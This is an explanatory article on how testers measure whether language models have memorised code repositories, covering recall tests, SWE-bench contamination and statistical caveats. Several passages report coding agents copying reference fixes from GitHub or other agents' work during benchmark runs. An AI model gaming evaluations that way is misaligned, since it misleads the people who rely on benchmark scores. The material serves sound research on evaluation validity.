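# Testing whether a language model has memorised a code repository

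## What it means for a model to have memorised a repository

A language model is a program that predicts text, and current models learn to do this partly from public source code. People who use or study these models often want to know whether one has memorised a particular software project or writes code well enough to guess something close to it. One way to find out is a recall test, in which the tester asks the model about the project without giving it tools or access to the code, then compares its answers with the actual project. The questions can cover which files the project contains, which parameters a function takes, and how the function works line by line. The tester has to rely on the model's answers because training leaves no searchable copy of the files, only the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine its output.

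### Repositories, functions and tokens

A repository holds a software project's files and the history of changes to them. Each file has a path that gives its folder and name, such as `django/contrib/auth/validators.py` in the web framework Django. Developers save a set of changes as a commit, and its hash, a long string of letters and digits, identifies the exact state of every file at that moment. On GitHub, the best-known host of public code, anyone can make a fork, a full copy of a repository under their own account. A model's training data can therefore contain the same file many times and in several versions.

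Much of the code in these files consists of functions. A function has a signature, which gives its name and parameters, and a body, which contains the statements it runs. The computer game Quake III Arena contains a function with the signature `float Q_rsqrt( float number )`, which computes a fast approximation of 1/√x, a calculation used constantly in 3D graphics. According to King's *Quake III Arena and the fast inverse square root algorithm* (2023), it ran three to four times faster than the standard maths libraries of its day. Someone who knew the game's naming habits might guess the signature, but the body relies on the constant `0x5f3759df`, which a programmer would be very unlikely to choose by chance.

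A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Training adjusts the model's weights on a very large amount of text so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data contain little or nothing, so a model cannot have memorised code that first appeared well after it.

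To produce text, the trained model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt leads to the same output. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the output varies. The probability of sampling a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9 at every step of a 50-token passage, greedy decoding will reproduce the passage every time, but sampling will reproduce it with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about once in two hundred attempts.

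### The Copilot case and the reasons for testing

In the summer of 2021 GitHub released a preview of Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a programmer types. Armin Ronacher, a well-known open-source developer, soon showed it writing out the Quake III function verbatim. He did this deliberately, with a prompt that nearly named the function. *Is GitHub a derivative work of GPL'd software?* (DeVault, 2021) pointed out that the game's code is under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires derivative works to adopt the same terms. DeVault, who runs a competitor to GitHub, noted in *GitHub Copilot and open source laundering* (2022) that Copilot had attached the wrong licence and author to the function.

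GitHub (2021) counted how often this happens in ordinary work, using an internal trial with nearly 300 employees. Out of 453,780 Python suggestions, an automatic filter kept 473 that shared a run of at least 60 words or symbols with the training code. After a reviewer removed repeats, standard lists such as the prime numbers, and code that almost everyone writes the same way, 41 recitations remained, or about one for every ten weeks of a user's work. All 41 appeared in at least ten files of public code, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. The Quake function is also widely copied, so a model that can write it out may have memorised nothing else from the Quake III repository. A test of a whole repository therefore has to include its ordinary files.

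The legal question that DeVault raised is still one of the main reasons for testing. Even permissive licences such as the MIT License require anyone who copies a substantial part of the code to keep the copyright notice, so a model that recites code without the notice puts its user in breach without warning. How far copyright applies here is open to argument. TechnoLlama's legal commentary *Is GitHub's Copilot potentially infringing copyright?* argues that infringement requires substantial reproduction, and that very common code may not derive from any one training copy.

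Companies also worry about code that was never public. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) point out that model developers increasingly draw training data from users' coding sessions. This data can include proprietary logic, such as that used in trading or recommendation systems. Earlier studies recovered secrets such as API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach online services.

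Most recent recall tests are meant to check whether coding benchmarks are valid. SWE-bench Verified, the best known of these benchmarks, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python repositories. Each task gives the model a real bug report (an "issue") and the repository as it stood before the fix. The model's change is then checked with tests it cannot see. The human-written fix, called the reference patch, has always been public, and *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) notes that training corpora often include the repositories from which such benchmarks come. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It found that every frontier model it analysed could reproduce the reference patch, or verbatim details of the problem statement,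 for some tasks, and that many of the benchmark's tests were faulty.

### A definition of extractable memorisation

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the definition from which much later work started. A string *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contain a *k*-token string *p* followed directly by *s*, and the model outputs *s* when prompted with *p* under greedy decoding. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", and the model completes "My phone number is" with that number, the number is extractable with four words of context.

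Carlini and colleagues applied this to models whose training data were public. They gave each model the beginning of a training passage and counted the passage as extractable only if the model's next 50 tokens matched the original exactly. From a model with 6 billion weights, they extracted 33% of the passages with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450. They deliberately over-represented duplicated text in this sample. For the training set as a whole, they estimated that at least 1% was memorised.

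*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) showed that exact matching can miss memorised code when details such as variable names change. By then Copilot had an optional filter that blocked suggestions matching public code. The researchers typed the opening of the Quake function with French variable names, such as `nombre` for `number`. Copilot completed the function in the same style, including the constant, and the filter let it through. They proposed a near-verbatim criterion, which counts a continuation as memorised if its BLEU score against the original, a measure of overlap in short runs of words, exceeds 0.75. In some settings this doubled the count. They also warned that the threshold could overcount or undercount memorisation.

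The definition can also count a passage as memorised when the model has not memorised it, because some text is easy to predict. Carlini and colleagues tested the same passages on GPT-2, which had trained on different data, and it completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on them. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into the definition. It counts a passage as extractable only if the model's probability of producing it is too high for comparable text from outside the training data, and high enough that the model would almost certainly output it within a realistic number of attempts. A stricter related definition, counterfactual memorisation, requires that a similar model that did not train on the passage fails to reproduce it.

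### Four different claims

The statement that a model "has memorised" a repository can stand for any of four claims:

- **Exposure:** the repository, or a copy of it, was in the training data.
- **Output:** the model can write out the code, exactly or nearly so.
- **Facts:** the model can state things about the repository, such as its layout, the names in it or its design.
- **Use:** the model draws on any of this when it works on a task.

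Models do not memorise everything they train on, and Cooper and colleagues stress that a failure to extract a passage is no evidence that it was missing from the training data. Successful extraction is stronger evidence that the passage was in the training data, at least if the passage is long and unusual, but it does not identify the source. For example, the Quake function exists in many places outside the game's repository. A GitHub user, kvpb, posted it as a standalone snippet, and a model could have learned it from there.

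A model can learn facts about a repository from documentation, release notes or discussion forums without having seen the code. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to separate the levels of recall. They revealed the issue text of SWE-bench Verified tasks to a model piece by piece, and human experts judged whether its answers contained specific information that the prompt had not supplied. Every model in the study showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks, ranging from the names of affected files or symbols to the fix itself. Recall of patch or test content was less common, and the lowest rate for any model was 18%.

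Whether a model uses what it can recall is the hardest of the four to establish, and it is the one that matters for benchmark scores. Sometimes the use is visible in the model's reasoning. The tests for one Django task require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue text does not specify. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, while solving the task, wrote in its reasoning that this parameter was added around Django 4.1. That knowledge comes from release notes, and it gave the model the parameter the tests required.

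In other cases, what a model can recite differs from what it uses. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave models the first 40% of a hunk, one contiguous block of lines in a code change, and asked them to continue it. Claude Opus 5.5 continued 78 of 407 hunks near-verbatim, 27 of them exactly. When the same model worked as a coding agent on the requests behind those 27 hunks, its solutions contained on average only a fifth of the lines in those hunks. It also did no measurably better on the repositories it could recite, although the margin of error was wide. Chen and colleagues found signs of less literal use. They disguised repositories by renaming files and functions, reordering definitions and rewriting code without changing what it did, and they reworded the issue text. Success rates on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, but they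 held steady on tasks newer than the models. The studies cover different models and tasks, but together they suggest that familiarity with a project's names and layout may help an agent more than the ability to recite its code.

### What the test needs

Recall is easy to confuse with retrieval, so a recall test has to cut the model off from every place where it could look up the answer. Results from coding agents, which are models that can run commands and often browse the web, show the scale of the problem. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da et al., 2026) reports that one frontier model copied reference solutions verbatim from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved only 237 of those tasks. In an audit of an early version of *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for software documentation, 31% of runs had retrieved the original change from the web, even though the benchmark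 masked the project's identity. Another 6% had copied from other agents' earlier work on the same machine.

Restricting only some of an agent's tools often leaves it another way to find the answer. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) warns that an agent without its web tools can still download the fix if it has a command line. Dan and colleagues had to remove the later history from their copies of the repositories, because earlier benchmark containers had included the future commits that held the fix. They also had to switch off web tools that ran outside the sealed environment. A recall test avoids most of these problems by giving the model only a prompt, but the prompt must not contain the answer. When Liang and colleagues asked models which file a bug was in, they supplied only the repository's name and the issue text, and they reported separate results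 for issues that did not mention a file path.

The tester also needs a fixed version of the repository to mark the answers against, because files move and functions change from one commit to the next. The snippet that kvpb posted has a suitably precise reference: the repository `id-Software/Quake-III-Arena`, a full commit hash, the file `code/game/q_math.c`, and lines 546 to 581. In one of OpenAI's probes, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and a condition from the file `astropy/table/table.py` in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The reference patch for that task deletes those lines, so the answer shows excellent recall of the commit before the fix but describes code that is gone from the next one. If developers rewrote a function after the model's knowledge cutoff, a wrong answer about the new version is not evidence of poor memory, so the tester should choose a commit from before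 the cutoff or leave out the files that have changed since.

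## Recalling file names, paths and symbols

Once the commit is fixed, the easiest things to test are file names, paths and symbols (functions, classes and anything else named in the code). The answers are short, and a script can check them against the repository. Names are also the easiest part of a project to guess, because programmers choose them to be predictable. A model that has never seen a particular Python project can still expect it to have a `setup.py` and a folder of tests. Testers can ask a model to list all the files, place a named file in the folder tree, name a function or class in a given file, or name the file that an issue report concerns. Guessing affects the score differently in each of these tasks.

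### Listing the files

The tester gives the model the repository's name, ideally with a version or date, and asks for the paths of all its files. The tester then calculates precision, the share of the listed paths that exist in the repository, and recall, the share of the repository's paths that the model listed.

Recall of distinctive file names is the figure to look at, because a model can guess generic names such as `README.md`, `setup.py` or `utils.py` without having memorised the repository. Suppose a repository has 40 files, 12 of them with generic names. The model lists 30 paths and gets 18 right, including all 12 generic ones. Its precision is 60% (18 of 30) and its recall is 45% (18 of 40), but it found only 6 of the 28 files with distinctive names, or 21%. A program that printed the same 12 generic names for every project would reach 100% precision and 30% recall here with no information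 about the repository.

To decide which names are generic, the tester can count how often each one occurs in other repositories of the same language and kind, and set the cutoff before seeing the model's answers. This misses some names that are easy to guess. The main folder of a Python project usually has the same name as the project, which the prompt already gives, and a plotting library is likely to have a file about colours.

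Recall of file paths is also harder to measure in large repositories. In *Code-QA-Bench*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) counted the Python files in ten of the twelve repositories behind SWE-bench Verified. They found 151 in seaborn, a library for statistical charts, and 2,894 in Django. At roughly ten tokens per path, a full list for Django would take about 29,000 tokens. A model would probably stop long before that or summarise whole folders in a phrase, so its low recall would partly reflect the length of its answer. Asking about one folder at a time avoids this but tells the model that the folder exists. The tester also has to decide whether to count test files. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for mistakes, has 2,366 Python files, many of them short inputs for its own tests.

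### Placing a file in the tree

The tester gives the model the repository's name and a file's bare name, and the model has to give the full path. Each question has one answer, and the tester can choose distinctive files in advance, so generic names don't distort the results.

Asking a model which folder a file is in only works if the file's name occurs once in the repository. Django has a `validators.py` in both `django/contrib/auth` and `django/core`, and Python projects have an `__init__.py` in almost every folder. Even if the name is unique, a model may be able to guess the folder from it, as with `test_views.py`, which would probably be in a `tests` folder. If 30 of the 100 files in a test are in the same folder, a model can also score 30% by always answering with that folder. The tester can compute this baseline from the repository and should report it beside the model's score.

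### Naming a function or class

In this design the model receives a repository and a file path, and has to name a non-trivial function or class that the file defines. "Non-trivial" excludes common names, such as `main` or `run`, and should also exclude names that can be guessed from the path. For example, a model with no memory of Django's `django/contrib/auth/validators.py` might guess that it contains a class called `UsernameValidator`. The real classes are `ASCIIUsernameValidator` and `UnicodeUsernameValidator`, so a tester who accepted partial matches would give credit for the guess.

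A long file is easier than a short one because the model chooses which symbol to name. A file with fifty functions has fifty right answers, and the model can pick the best-known one. Well-known names also appear in documentation and tutorials, so it is better to ask about helper functions that nobody outside the project calls.

Zhang and colleagues asked four models, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, questions about their ten repositories, with and without access to the files. Each answer's score, between 0 and 1, was the average of another model's marks for accuracy, completeness and specificity. Without the files, the models averaged 0.50 on 528 questions whose answers lie in the code and 0.63 on 100 questions whose answers lie in the documentation. The gap is consistent with models remembering documentation better than code, but the researchers also produced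 the two sets of reference answers in different ways.

For the code questions, the researchers removed the documentation and comments. Of these, the questions about where something is located scored 0.48 without the files and 0.86 with them. The 0.48 does not mean that the models knew almost half the locations, because only the accuracy marks depend on whether an answer's claims are true, while the specificity marks are given for mentioning particular files and functions. Models readily give precise names even when much of what they say is wrong. On the documentation questions, Claude Opus 4.6 working from memory scored 4.05 out of 5 for specificity and 3.05 for accuracy, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 3.54 and 2.43.

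The same caution applies to the human-judged test by Chen and colleagues, which would count a good guess at the name of an affected file or symbol as the lowest level of recall. The model was given parts of the issue text and the task's identifier, such as `django__django-11999`, which contains the project's name and the number of the change. All the tasks were old enough for the models to have seen them in training, so the test does not show how often a model would name the right file for an unfamiliar task.

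### A comparison across the knowledge cutoff

One way to measure guessing is to ask the same questions about projects that appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff. The company Latentforce tested GPT-5.4 this way on command-line tools written in Rust. The model got 31 of 100 paths right for tools from before the cutoff and 16 of 90 for tools from after it. It got 20 of 50 symbols right for the earlier tools and 12 of 45 for the later ones.

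Memory of the newer tools can hardly explain the 16 correct paths. Cargo, the standard build tool for Rust, looks for a program's starting point in `src/main.rs` unless the developer sets another location, so a model that knows Rust can guess this path for a tool it has never seen. Names like `src/cli.rs` and `src/config.rs` are common too. If the older tools' paths were as easy to guess as the newer ones', guessing alone would have produced about 18 of the 31 correct paths, leaving about 13 that suggest memory.

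Whether the difference could be chance depends on the sample size. The usual test divides the difference between two proportions by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions, and p is the success rate of the two groups combined. A z above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. For paths, the rates are 31% and 17.8%, the standard error is 0.063, and z is about 2.1. For symbols, the rates are 40% and 26.7%, the standard error is 0.097, and z is about 1.4. Both differences are about 13 percentage points, but only the one for paths is significant, and only just. Detecting a difference of that size for symbols four times out of five would take roughly 190 questions in each group.

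The calculation also treats every question as independent, which overstates the significance of the result. A model that knows one path in a repository probably knows others in it. Dividing z by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ) corrects for this, where m is the number of questions per repository and ρ is the correlation between answers about the same repository. With ten questions per repository, a correlation of only 0.02 would reduce the z for paths from 2.11 to 1.94, below the threshold. The real correlation could easily be higher. The results are consistent with some memory of the older tools, but the test is too small to establish it.

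Latentforce also has a commercial interest in the question. According to *Latentforce*, an entry on the software review site G2, the company's product LatentGraph turns a codebase into a "living context graph" that AI agents can query. A finding that models know little about a codebase by themselves would help sell LatentGraph.

### The file that an issue report concerns

Liang and colleagues ran the largest test of path recall. They gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models from 2024 and 2025 only a repository's name and the text of an issue, and asked for the path of one file that contained the problem. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of any file that the reference patch changes.

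In one of their example issues, a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reports that the class `RidgeClassifierCV` rejects a parameter. The report includes code that imports `linear_model` from `sklearn`. The file to fix is `sklearn/linear_model/ridge.py`, so the report already contains most of its path.

To deal with such hints, Liang and colleagues also computed a filtered accuracy, which leaves out every issue that contains a file path or an import statement. They compared SWE-bench Verified with five other sets of tasks. The first is a sample of older tasks from the full SWE-bench that are not in the Verified subset. The second consists of newer issues from the same repositories, most of them from after the original benchmark's collection date. The third comes from seven other popular projects, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. The fourth, RefactorBench, consists of instructions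 for restructuring Python code, and the fifth uses C# projects. The ranges below, read from the paper's charts, run from the weakest to the strongest of the ten models.

| Set of tasks | Tasks | Accuracy | Issues that name the path | Filtered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 60–76% | 27% | 50–70% |
| Full SWE-bench, other tasks | 200 | 57–71% | 21% | 50–65% |
| Fresh issues, same repositories | 217 | 43–59% | 26% | 31–50% |
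| Seven outside repositories | 245 | 46–56% | 26% | 31–47% |
| RefactorBench | 39 | 17–51% | 3% | 15–50% |
| SWE-bench C# | 75 | 20–36% | 15% | 6–25% |

OpenAI's o3 scored highest on SWE-bench Verified, with 76% accuracy overall and 70% after filtering out issues that name the path. These figures imply that it was right on about 92% of the issues that do name the path, where the models mostly copied it. Copying does not explain the gap between the sets, because nearly the same share of issues name a path in SWE-bench Verified, the fresh issues and the outside repositories. For o3, filtering even slightly widens the gap between SWE-bench Verified and the outside repositories, from 21 to 23 points. However, the filter is simple and leaves in issues that name a class or function from which a model could work out the path.

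The paper's text does not match its charts. Liang and colleagues write that accuracy on outside repositories is at most 53%, but the chart shows 56% for Claude 4 Opus and 55% for o3. For the fresh issues, the text gives 50 to 68%, while the chart shows 43 to 59%. The first discrepancy is minor, but the second affects the argument.

Liang and colleagues infer from the results that models remember particular benchmark tasks and also have a "repository bias", a familiarity with the twelve SWE-bench projects that does not carry over to others. If familiarity with the projects helped, models should do better on fresh issues from those projects than on issues from outside. They do by the ranges in the text, but not by the charts, where four models did better on the fresh issues, four did better on the outside repositories, and two did equally well. The average difference is less than one point.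 So there is little sign in this task that knowing the layout of the twelve projects helps with a new issue.

The evidence that models remember particular tasks is better. All ten models scored lower on fresh issues than on SWE-bench Verified, by 17 points on average, although the projects were the same. Part of that gap could come from human reviewers having screened SWE-bench Verified, but the models also scored 9 to 19 points higher on the other, unscreened tasks from the full SWE-bench than on the fresh issues. The issues and fixes in both older sets had been public for longer and had circulated as part of a benchmark. Some of the drop may still have other causes, such as different proportions of tasks from each project, or newer issues concerning newer files that a model has seen less often.

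### Other differences between the sets

The comparison with outside repositories is harder to interpret, because the sets differ in more than exposure. For o3, the difference between 76% and 55% has a z of about 5.8, so it is not due to chance. But repository size might explain it, since a model choosing among thousands of files without seeing them should do worse than one choosing among a hundred. Liang and colleagues give average sizes for only three of their sets: 764 code files for SWE-bench Verified, 717 for the C# projects and 1,149 for RefactorBench. They give none for the outside repositories, although most of their argument about repository bias depends on them. The averages also depend on which files are counted. Zhang and colleagues found an average of 1,117 Python files in the ten SWE-bench repositories they counted.

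An experiment with a different purpose gives a rough idea of how much repository size matters. In *Repository-Aware File Path Retrieval via Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Yanuganti, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer questions about one project at a time with the relevant file paths. On new questions, it named exactly the right set of files 89% of the time for Flask, a web framework with 94 Python files, and 48% of the time for PyTorch, which has 3,940 Python files.

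Those two projects differed in more than size. Questions about PyTorch often had three or four files as their answer, and the researchers generated the questions differently for each project. When they used the same method and a similar number of training questions, the gap shrank to 13 points. The model scored 66% on Flask and 53% on FastAPI, another web framework, which has 1,016 Python files, ten times as many as Flask. The prompt may have included a list of files, because the researchers describe it once as a question alone and once as a question with such a list. But the PyTorch prompts averaged about 142 tokens, far too few to list 3,940 paths, so the model must have stored most of them in its weights. PyTorch is one of the seven outside repositories, so size could account for part of the gap that Liang and colleagues found there.

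The length of the issue matters too, because a longer report contains more clues. RefactorBench instructions average 15 tokens, against 451 for SWE-bench Verified, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes RefactorBench harder. The C# issues average 586 tokens and come from projects of similar size, so neither issue length nor project size explains why the models did so badly on them. A more likely reason is that public code and discussion contain much less about those particular projects. That difference in exposure applies to whole projects, so it does not show that the models remembered the SWE-bench tasks. There is again no figure for issue length for the outside repositories.

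Epoch AI, a research group, describes SWE-bench Verified as a test of simple bug fixes in a small set of well-known repositories. Liang and colleagues therefore looked for equally well-known outside repositories to compare, and NumPy, pandas and PyTorch surely qualify. But a model may have seen the main modules of pandas thousands of times and its internal ones hardly at all, so a fair comparison would have to match the files as well as the projects.

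### Supplying the file tree

In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which files a fix would change, first with only the issue text and then with the full list of file paths as well. They added the list to separate knowing the paths from understanding the issue. They used SWE-bench Verified, two sets of recent issues from the SWE-rebench benchmark, and 500 issues, screened by hand to remove vague ones, from five other popular Python projects, including Ansible and LangChain. The figures below are the shares of issues for which Claude 3.5 named at least one correct file.

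| Set of tasks | Issue text only | Issue text and file list |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73% | 84% |
| Five other popular projects | 43% | 69% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 35% | 87% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 34% | 74% |

Given only the issue text, Claude 3.5 did about twice as well on SWE-bench Verified as on the January 2025 issues. When it was also given the list of paths, the difference disappeared. The January issues were therefore no harder to understand, and the model did better on SWE-bench Verified because it knew the file names. Similarly, Claude 3.7 scored 71% against 39% without the list and 82% on both sets with it. The recent sets are small, with 109 and 50 issues, but a drop from a 38-point gap to none is too large to be chance.

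For the five other projects, the list only halved the gap, from 30 points to 15. The remaining 15 points must come from something other than knowledge of paths, such as harder issues or larger projects. Prathifkumar and colleagues conclude that the benchmark's tasks leaked into training, because otherwise the models should have done as well on other popular projects. Their experiment cannot distinguish this from the models knowing the layout of the SWE-bench projects better. The fresh issues used by Liang and colleagues are more direct evidence because they come from the same projects, and they suggest that the tasks leaked.

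Prathifkumar and colleagues also report a much larger gap when an answer had to include every file that the real fix changed. Without the list, Claude 3.5 succeeded on 65% of SWE-bench Verified issues and 12% of those from the five other projects. This measure depends on how many files a fix changes, so a model that knew both sets of projects equally well would still score much lower on the one with larger fixes. On SWE-bench Verified, nearly nine in ten of the answers that contained at least one right file contained them all, which suggests that most of its fixes change a single file. On the other projects, fewer than three in ten did.

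### What names are worth to an agent

Chen and colleagues disguised the repositories in SWE-bench Verified and also tested each change separately. Replacing a project's own names throughout with invented ones had by far the largest effect, even though a coding agent can look up every path and symbol. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, could become `LedgerSuite`. This renaming lowered success rates by 7.4 points for GPT-5.1, 6.4 for GPT-5.4-mini and 6.0 for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Reordering or rewriting the code lowered them by 0.8 to 3.4 points, and rewording the issue by at most 2.0.

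The agents also had to do more work in the disguised repository. In one Django task, an agent with the original names searched the right folder almost immediately and finished in 37 actions. In the disguised version, where that folder was called `storage_engine/object_models`, it took 217 actions to reach the same fix.

Renaming also makes code harder to follow, even for a programmer new to Django, because `LedgerSuite` doesn't describe a set of database query results the way `QuerySet` does. GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 of the 110 newer tasks both with and without the full disguise, but this is only weak evidence against such an effect, because the sample is too small to rule out a moderate drop. The number of actions is more informative. It rose by 8% on the new tasks and by 76% on SWE-bench Verified. If confusing names were the only cause, it should have risen sharply on the new tasks as well.

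## Recalling signatures and function bodies

A function's body is harder to guess than its name, so reproducing one is better evidence of memorisation than listing files. But testers often have to include some code in the prompt to get the model to reproduce a body. Carlini and colleagues found that longer prompts elicit more memorised text. Longer prompts also give the model more information from which to guess the answer. Test prompts range from a bare function name to a complete file with one word missing, and a correct answer is weaker evidence of memorisation when the prompt is longer.

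### A name and no code

In the simplest test, the tester gives the model the names of a repository and a function, along with the file path, and asks for the function's code. The prompt contains none of that code, so a long exact match is strong evidence of memorisation if the function is specific to that project. A match is weaker evidence if the function implements a textbook algorithm, because the model can work out what to write from the name alone.

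Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, distinguish three ways a model can produce such a function. It can synthesise the function by reasoning from the problem, retrieve it by rebuilding an algorithm it knows, or recite it by replaying stored training text almost word for word. They tested 15 models, with 7 to 34 billion weights, on 77 well-known algorithms in seven programming languages. The prompt gave the algorithm's name, the required signature and one test input, and an answer passed if the program printed the right output. On average the models passed 41.2% of the time. These algorithms appear in thousands of public repositories, so if a model fails to write a function correctly, that is poor evidence that it never saw it.

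Success is also weak evidence that a model has memorised a particular repository. In one study, ten models implemented Prim's algorithm, which finds the links with the lowest total weight that connect all the points of a network. The programs' running times fell into two groups, each close to that of a different reference implementation, which the researchers took as a sign that the models drew on different existing programs. Some of these programs might closely match a repository's version of Prim's algorithm even though the models learned them elsewhere.

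*E2E-SWE* (2026) has coding agents build a whole program from a written specification, then measures what share of the 12-token sequences in each agent's code also occur in the public repository behind the task. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks, and 75% on 8 to 13 of them. Eight other models never exceeded 50%. All the models worked from the same specifications, so these alone cannot explain the difference. The difference is evidence of memorisation only if the agents could not download the original repository.

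### The signature, then the body

A tester can ask for only the signature of a named function, meaning its parameters in order with their default values. As with names, the model could have learned a public function's signature from documentation or other people's programs. The scikit-learn issue about `RidgeClassifierCV` includes a call that names three parameters, `alphas`, `normalize` and `store_cv_values`. The right answer also depends on the commit, since the class accepts `store_cv_values` only after the fix.

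Other code can reveal part of a function's signature, even if the function is internal. For example, Astropy's helper `_coord_matrix(model, pos, noutp)` is called nearby as `_coord_matrix(right, 'right', noutp)`. From that call, a model could infer that the helper takes three parameters and that the last is probably `noutp`, but it would have to know or guess `model` and `pos`. Models' memory for such details seems patchy. On Zhang and colleagues' questions about signatures, control flow and class hierarchies, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.44 from memory and 0.89 when it could read the files.

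The next step is to give the model a function's signature and ask for the body. Meeus and colleagues gave models the signature and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, and had them continue with greedy decoding. They left out the docstring, the description at the top of a Python function, so that the models weren't told what the function should do. They chose functions of 10 to 50 lines that contained logic an owner might want to protect.

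A descriptive name and well-named parameters in the prompt often imply most of a short body, and the preceding code shows the project's imports and style. To find out how many bodies a model could reproduce from these clues alone, the researchers gave the same prompts to an earlier version of the model, from before it trained on this particular collection of code. For one set of Python functions, the later version of OLMo-3-32B, an open model, wrote 1.6% of the bodies near-verbatim, compared with 1.2% for the earlier version. Only 0.5% of the functions were reproduced by the later version but not the earlier one.

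The earlier version's rate for Rust functions was 4.3%. Its training data may have included near-identical code, or the functions may simply have been predictable. A tester who used only the later model would have attributed all its matches to memorisation of the collection, although roughly two thirds did not depend on it.

### A file with one function cut out

In their function-reproduction task, Liang and colleagues took the files that each benchmark task's reference patch changes and replaced each function the patch modifies with a numbered comment. The model received the rest of the file, the issue text, the repository's name, and the name and path of each missing function. It had to write the functions in full, including their signatures, in one answer and without access to the repository.

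The score is the percentage of five-token sequences in the model's answer that also occur in the correct function. The researchers tested eight models released in 2024 and 2025 on the same six sets of tasks they used to test recall of file paths.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Full SWE-bench, other tasks | Fresh issues, same repositories | Seven outside repositories | RefactorBench | SWE-bench C# |
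|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 34.9 | 28.7 | 18.2 | 13.9 | 18.1 | 16.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 27.6 | 26.2 | 16.5 | 11.7 | 17.0 | 15.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.5 | 16.4 | 11.1 | 9.2 | 11.8 | 12.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15.0 | 14.1 | 9.8 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 13.9 | 10.6 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 12.7 | 10.8 | 7.7 | 6.6 | 9.9 | 11.4 |
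| GPT-4.1 | 8.3 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 8.9 | 11.5 |
| o3-mini | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 9.8 |

The prompt contains more information about the missing functions than Liang and colleagues allow when they argue that the models could not have derived them, and that high overlap must therefore come from memory. The rest of the file shows how other functions call the missing one, which helper functions are available and how the project formats its code. The issue describes what the function gets wrong and sometimes quotes the faulty lines. Five tokens is also a short run, about the length of `if value is None:`, so some overlap is certain even for a model that has never seen the project. Liang and colleagues themselves note, when discussing earlier methods, that any working solution will share some text with the reference.

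A score therefore means little without a comparison, and the best one is with the fresh issues from the same repositories. Every model's overlap was 1.4 to 1.9 times as high on SWE-bench Verified as on the fresh issues. Part of Claude 4 Opus's 34.9% reflects how it writes code in general, since it also scored almost twice as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the fresh issues. The comparison may understate memorisation, because the fresh issues are only newer than the original benchmark, and the 2025 models could have seen some of their fixes.

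The C# scores are harder to interpret. o3-mini scored 9.8% in C# against 3.6% on SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-4.1 also scored higher in C#, although the file-path test had suggested that models know these C# projects least. The higher scores are more likely due to C#'s phrasing, which is more fixed than Python's and so raises the overlap between any two pieces of code. Comparing languages would need a separate baseline for each.

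#### The buggy version and the fixed version

Each missing function exists in two versions, the one with the bug and the one after the fix. Liang and colleagues measured each answer's overlap with both and subtracted:

difference = overlap with the fixed version − overlap with the buggy version

The Claude models' answers were closer to the fixed version of the code than to the buggy version on SWE-bench Verified, the other SWE-bench tasks and the outside repositories, by roughly 2 to 6 points. The OpenAI models' answers leaned the same way, but generally by less than 2 points. On the fresh issues, six of the eight models gave answers closer to the buggy version, and the exceptions were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. The researchers conclude that models reproduce fixes they saw in training but cannot reproduce fixes they have not seen.

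Each model's overlaps with the fixed and buggy functions differ little compared with the size of the overlaps. Claude 4 Opus had the largest difference on SWE-bench Verified, about 6 points. Its answers overlapped by 34.9% with the fixed functions and by about 29% with the buggy ones. A fix usually changes only a few lines, and most of the text the model reproduced is in both versions. Its high score is evidence that it knew these functions, but only a small part of that score is evidence about whether it knew the fixes.

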